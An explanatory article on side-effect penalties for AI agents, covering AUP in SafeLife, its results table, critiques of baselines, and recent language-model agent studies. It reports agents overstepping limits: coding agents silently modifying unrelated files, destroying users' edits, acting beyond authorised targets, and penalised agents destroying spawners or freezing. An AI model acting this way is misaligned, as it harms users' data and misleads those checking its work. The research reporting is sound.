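Giving every state a random reward, as in the gridworlds, doesn't work in SafeLife because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values of billions of unrelated rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses an auxiliary reward learned from what the agent sees.

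The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program saves pictures of its surroundings. The program then uses these pictures to train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each picture into a single number, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that number. For the rebuilding to work, the number has to reflect some large-scale feature of the scene, but nobody chooses which one.

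The encoder's output then becomes the only auxiliary reward. Another network learns this reward's Q-values, $Q_1$, over a million steps and is then frozen. A new agent then trains for 3.9 million steps with a penalty of $\lambda\,|Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,\varnothing)|$, without the rescaling used in the gridworld version. During this training, the weight $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent can learn its task while the penalty is still small and then has to find a way to do it with fewer side effects. If the weight is too high too early, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing and never adapts.

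This schedule reverses the gridworld paper's advice to start with a high weight and lower it. It works in a simulator, where damage during training doesn't matter. A robot in a real factory could not safely begin with 100,000 random actions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can still make damaging mistakes while it learns.

### Results on four tasks

The main comparison is with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that here receives only the task reward. The AUP agent uses the same algorithm with the penalty added. A third agent, which Turner and colleagues call Naive, loses reward for every cell that differs from its state at the start of the episode.

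In the "append" tasks, the agent creates cells in goal areas, and in the "prune" task, it removes red cells. "Still" means the level has no spawners, and the easy version of append-still has fewer green cells.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Naive agent compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
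| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The researchers tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, where AUP reduced side effects most, so the other three tasks are a fairer test. Of these, the most encouraging result is on append-spawn, where the AUP agent did less damage than PPO, earned more reward, and took 67% as long to finish. On append-still it also did less damage than PPO but was slower, with episodes of about 780 steps compared with 472.

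In his thesis, Turner summarises these experiments as showing that AUP works in complex environments without sacrificing task performance. This is true of three of the four tasks, but not of append-still.

A penalty can increase the task reward only if the agent doesn't already have the best possible policy, and neither of these agents had it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happens to make learning easier by acting as a series of hints, since the AUP agent learned quickly once its penalised training began. The comparison also depends on the algorithm. On append-still-easy, an unpenalised agent that used DQN, another standard method, learned more slowly than the AUP agent but eventually earned more reward.

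### What happens when every change has a price

The Naive agent's good results in the static tasks are unsurprising. Without spawners, the green cells would have stayed where they were, so they are the same in the starting state and the inaction baseline. A penalty on every changed cell is then close to the score. These levels, like the Box world, can't show whether the starting-state baseline is a good choice.

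In append-spawn, new yellow cells keep appearing, and the Naive agent loses reward for changes it did not cause. It usually earned no reward from its task, and Turner and colleagues write that it "erratically wanders the environment". This result is consistent with the sushi belt argument against the starting-state baseline.

The result doesn't prove that the baseline was at fault, because the Naive agent also uses a different deviation measure. It counts changed cells, while AUP measures changes in what the agent can achieve. A proposition in the 2020 paper shows how much this can matter. If the state after an action and the state after a no-op are reliably within $k$ steps of each other in both directions, then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, their values differ by at most

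$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 4.7 for a change that takes five, and 33 for an irreversible change. AUP therefore gives an agent only a small penalty for moving a crate if it can move it back, while the Naive agent is penalized for each displaced cell, however easy the repair. A clean test of the baselines would use a cell-count penalty for both agents, measured against the starting state for one and against the result of a no-op for the other.

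An agent might also wander erratically because it can't learn anything, rather than because it has a reason to interfere. Wainwright and Eckersley had trained agents with a similar penalty and found that it produced large losses early in each episode. These losses varied so much that they drowned out the reward for the task.

Their own experiments give much more direct evidence of interference. Agents had to remove red cells in levels that also had spawners, and were penalized a fixed amount for each cell that differed from the starting state. The table gives average results on 100 test levels, with task performance and both side-effect scores scaled by their largest possible values.

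| Penalty per changed cell | Task performance | Steps | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The agent with no penalty had a yellow score of about 0.1, which is only random variation, so it left the yellow patterns alone. At a penalty of 0.5, the agent still did most of its task, but it stayed for nearly all of the thousand steps allowed and removed almost everything the spawners produced. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns. This is the sushi problem in a world with far more states. At a penalty of 1.5, the agent hardly did anything, so both the disturbance and the task performance disappeared.

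In levels where the task was to create cells, the yellow score stayed near 0.1 until the penalty reached 1.5. This is probably because the agents had an incentive to interfere but had too little practice at removing cells to do it well.

The 2020 experiments did not include a yellow score, so AUP's low side-effect score in append-spawn shows only that the agent spared green patterns. It may still have destroyed spawners. The stepwise baseline should remove the incentive to destroy spawners, but the published score can't confirm this.

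### Why one auxiliary reward was enough

In SafeLife one auxiliary reward was enough, compared with about five in the crate world. Turner and colleagues had expected more auxiliary rewards to help, but four or eight worked worse than one. They suggest, as they did for the gridworlds, that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals increase and decrease together, so damage can be detected by measuring its ability to achieve almost any one of them. That would explain why one auxiliary reward is enough, but not why adding more made the results worse.

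The design of the comparison may partly explain the result. When the researchers varied the number of auxiliary rewards, they kept the encoder's output to a single number. By their description, every auxiliary reward was then that same number, or at most a multiple of it. Four networks learning from such rewards would give four estimates of the same ability. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether a more varied set of goals would help.

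The researchers also tried encoders that output 4, 16 or 64 numbers, which they combined into a reward using random weights. Longer outputs usually led to more side effects. Their rewards were harder to learn, which probably made the Q-values less accurate. But one number may not be enough when the agent must handle many levels. The task reward under the one-number encoder fell as the researchers added levels, and when every episode took place in a new level, a 16-number encoder could reduce side effects without reducing the task reward.

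The researchers trained most of the agents on sets of only eight levels and tested them on those same levels. The results varied considerably from one set to another. In the main comparison, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as PPO on append-still-easy. In separate trials of different settings, the same default version caused just over half as many as PPO on that task and earned 98% of PPO's reward. The 27.8% figure is therefore better read as a good result for AUP than as a typical one. The finding that AUP causes fewer side effects than PPO is more reliable, because it held for even the worst version of AUP at every number of levels tried.

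Another version of AUP had no encoder and used a random weighting of the picture as its auxiliary reward. On prune-still-easy, it was no safer than PPO. The paper contradicts itself about append-spawn. It first says this version did extremely poorly, then says it matched standard AUP on reward and caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO. Its discussion repeats the second claim.

The method is also sensitive to the penalty weight. A final weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Errors in the learned values probably contribute to this. They never add a penalty for a no-op, but they do for any other action, even a harmless step to the left, because its estimate differs slightly from the no-op's. A high weight makes these small penalties a strong reason to stand still.

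### A penalty that leaves someone trapped

Later work with learned agents returned to small grids. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used random auxiliary rewards and a stepwise no-op baseline, but penalised only losses. Their test is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at each step, so this reward gives it no direct reason to protect the vat or save the person inside.

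In one level, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed it to get past, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the side-effect penalty added, the agent left the vat intact in nearly every episode and freed the person in only 0.3%. The penalty worked as designed, since the person would also have stayed trapped if the agent had taken a no-op instead.

Tong and colleagues corrected this by adding a second term, which estimates how the agent's action would change its auxiliary Q-values if it were in the other person's position. Smashing the vat raises those values, so the agent earns a reward for the rescue. With both terms, the agent freed the person in 99.8% of episodes, and in a similar level with an empty vat, it left the vat intact in 99.2%. The added reward is meant to give the agent a reason to depart from the default, so doing nothing is no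 longer always its best choice when it has no task.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that AUP protects the agent's own options. It proposes instead that the agent pursue its own objective only within the constraint of what is acceptable to the person receiving care.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Agents built on language models now edit files, send email and change business records, so side effects now occur outside test worlds too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often go beyond their tasks while appearing to complete them. On file-management tasks they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases, and on system tasks they left behind test or draft scripts that no one had requested in up to 79% of runs. Tests of the finished task did not detect these changes.

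*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reuses AUP's form of penalty for such agents, with a conservative fallback action as the reference. But no developer of leading models appears to have publicly reported training such an agent with AUP, relative reachability or a similar penalty. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished models.

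Developers who train against side effects can target a particular kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they found a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. A penalty for any difference from the starting files would have made this problem worse, because the model could have reduced the penalty by reverting the user's edits. Under a stepwise baseline, the edits would also be present after a no-op, so the agent would gain nothing by removing them. OpenAI's reward addresses the problem directly, but only for the kind of damage its designers had noticed.

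Tests of current models also use a different reference, comparing a model's actions with what the user authorised rather than with what would have happened if the model had done nothing. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work, such as unauthorised transactions.

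*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of reference explicit. It treats an outcome as unintended if the user didn't ask for it and a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. If a user asks an agent to delete temporary files, for example, deleting unrelated files from the same folder is unintended. Unlike a no-op baseline, this comparison excludes effects that the task requires. However, it requires understanding the instruction well enough to judge what a careful agent would have done. The gridworld agents had no instructions to interpret, but a language model can at least attempt that judgement.

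Checking for other changes is still difficult. The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested record exists, but not that the agent left other records alone. A separate audit of the agents' actions found few unrequested changes, although according to the paper they are likely to be more common in harder tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds a review of the whole run to look for extras, such as an unwanted item in a shopping cart, because a checklist written in advance can't include every possible mistake.

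*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate" (look at data before changing it). Agents trained on the outcome alone learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules. With the penalty, nearly all episodes were free of violations, and the success rate stayed high. This is good evidence that a penalty can change how a language-model agent does a task without stopping it from succeeding, but the designer still has to write the rules.

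Kovalenko and Redchych try to make such rules more general by labelling each tool by its effect. A tool either only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment. The agent has to ask the user before using a tool of the last kind. Small models learned to ask with the tools they had trained on, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones, partly because they had associated asking with the tools' names instead of their effects.
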